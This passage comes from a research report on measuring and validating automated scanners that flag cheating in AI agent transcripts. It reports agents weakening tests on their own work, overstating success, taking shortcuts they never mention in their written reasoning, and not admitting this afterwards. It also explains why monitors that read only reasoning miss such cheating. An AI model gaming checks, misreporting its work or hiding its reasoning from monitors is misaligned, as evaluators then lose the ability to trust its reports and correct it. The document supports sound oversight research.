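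In the example, this gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. But the answer is very sensitive to the estimate of the false-alarm rate. An evaluator who thought the rate was 4.5% would get 158 cases of cheating, and one who thought it was 5.5% would get 41. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 labelled transcripts without cheating.

Reading the 585 flagged transcripts, as CAISI did with its detections, is much less work. It removes the false alarms and leaves the 90 real cases, a reliable lower bound on the number of real cases. The ten missed cases are harder to find because they are spread among the other 9,415 transcripts, and a random sample of 500 of these would more likely than not contain none of them.

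Using several scanners can help too. If three scanners had the error rates in the example and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 97 of the 100 real cases and raise only 72 false alarms. Language models often make similar mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

### Published checks on real scanners

Few evaluators have published error rates for their scanners, although most have done some checking:

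- UK AISI spot-checked its 2025 scanner and suggested that statistical validation would have been better.
- CAISI confirmed its successful cases by hand but gave no recall for its reviewers.
- For its 2026 study, UK AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, in order to estimate how many it missed. The post does not state the result, but it treats the published rates as lower bounds.

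*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found that 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Over several rounds of checking, the researchers tried their instructions for the judging model on 100 random sessions, read cases that the model had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. While refining the instructions, they also had a second model argue against each severe verdict.

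These checks mainly targeted false alarms, which makes sense for such a rare behaviour. But the study gives no false-alarm rate, and a rate of 1% would account for about half of the severe cases. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user's sessions, perhaps because that user had written explicit code-review rules that an agent could break. The researchers published their instructions and data, so others can label some of the sessions and estimate the error rates themselves.

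OpenAI used more human reviewers in an audit of a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated system flagged tasks that seemed faulty, and five experienced software engineers then independently reviewed each flagged task. This takes a lot of work, but the benchmark's public part has only 731 tasks. An evaluator with 10,000 long transcripts could not review each one as thoroughly.

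Accuracy also depends on what the scanner is meant to detect. Dubois and colleagues say that current scanners do well on some explicit signs of cheating but less well on subtle ones. The refusal scanner's near-perfect score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a cheating scanner would perform.

### What another evaluator can repeat

Saved transcripts are a good basis for reproducible work because they stay the same, whereas an agent may take different actions if it is run again. The SWE-bench project publishes transcripts from its leaderboard. When people discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, others checked those transcripts to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it.

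A query gives the same result every time if the collection of transcripts hasn't changed. The script behind an analysis plan also records the prompt and the model's name and answer format, so a second evaluator can see exactly what the first one asked. Most dashboards record less than this about their state.

The model's reading is less certain, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Docent saves each answer and reuses it if nothing in that step has changed. This keeps a published table stable, but re-running the script doesn't test whether the model would give the same verdicts again. To test this, an evaluator has to request fresh readings and compare them transcript by transcript, since two readings could each flag 585 transcripts but not the same ones. Dubois and colleagues list how much the readings vary between runs as an open question.

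UK AISI limited the variation by using a dated version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers most predictable. Once OpenAI withdraws that version, other people can inspect the stored answers but cannot reproduce them. They can run the same prompt on a newer model, but Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole scanner again after such a change. Human labels make revalidation much easier because they do not depend on any model. An evaluator who keeps the labelled transcripts can test each new scanner on them.

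Some evaluators cannot share their transcripts, for example because the tasks are secret. CAISI suggests that they publish a representative part or at least describe their settings and review methods. Readers could then judge the method but not check the results.

### Cheating that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but checking only that reasoning for cheating can be misleading. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so a scanner that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

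UK AISI found a similar weakness in its 2026 study, where models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Scanners therefore need to cover an agent's actions as well as its words. UK AISI's 2025 scanner covered only the agents' commentary, while its 2026 monitor covered both reasoning and actions. Actions can be ambiguous too. In CAISI's transcripts, agents used the internet mostly to install software. This was usually legitimate, but in some cases they installed a newer version of a program to see how someone else had fixed the bug.

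### Whether evaluators overtrust these tools

No published experiment seems to have tested whether evaluators overtrust Docent, Inspect Scout or similar tools. The validation studies measure how often a scanner is right, but not whether people notice when it is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from other settings, such as the loan experiment in which people with a chat assistant accepted more of an AI's errors. Professional evaluators know more about language models than those participants did, and many look for faults as part of their job, so they may well be more careful.

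Users can click on a citation to read what the agent did, which should reduce over-reliance if they do it. How often they do is unknown, and they may check less often after the first fifty citations turn out to be correct.

Caveats can also be lost when results are summarised. UK AISI's case study explains that GPT-4.1 produced the figures on agents giving up and that staff only spot-checked them. The institute's summary repeats that some agents declared the task unsolvable in about 30% of their messages, but does not mention the GPT-4.1 scanner. The figure may be quite accurate, but someone who reads only the summary has no reason to question how it was produced.

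Researchers could test for overtrust with a fairly simple experiment. They would give evaluators a scanner that makes realistic mistakes and a set of transcripts in which the researchers already know every case of cheating. Some evaluators would see only the number of flags, while others would also see the scanner's precision and recall for that set. All of them could open any transcript. The researchers would record how many transcripts each person opened, how many false flags they accepted, and how much cheating they reported. In the worked example, anyone who reported 585 cases would have trusted the scanner too much.
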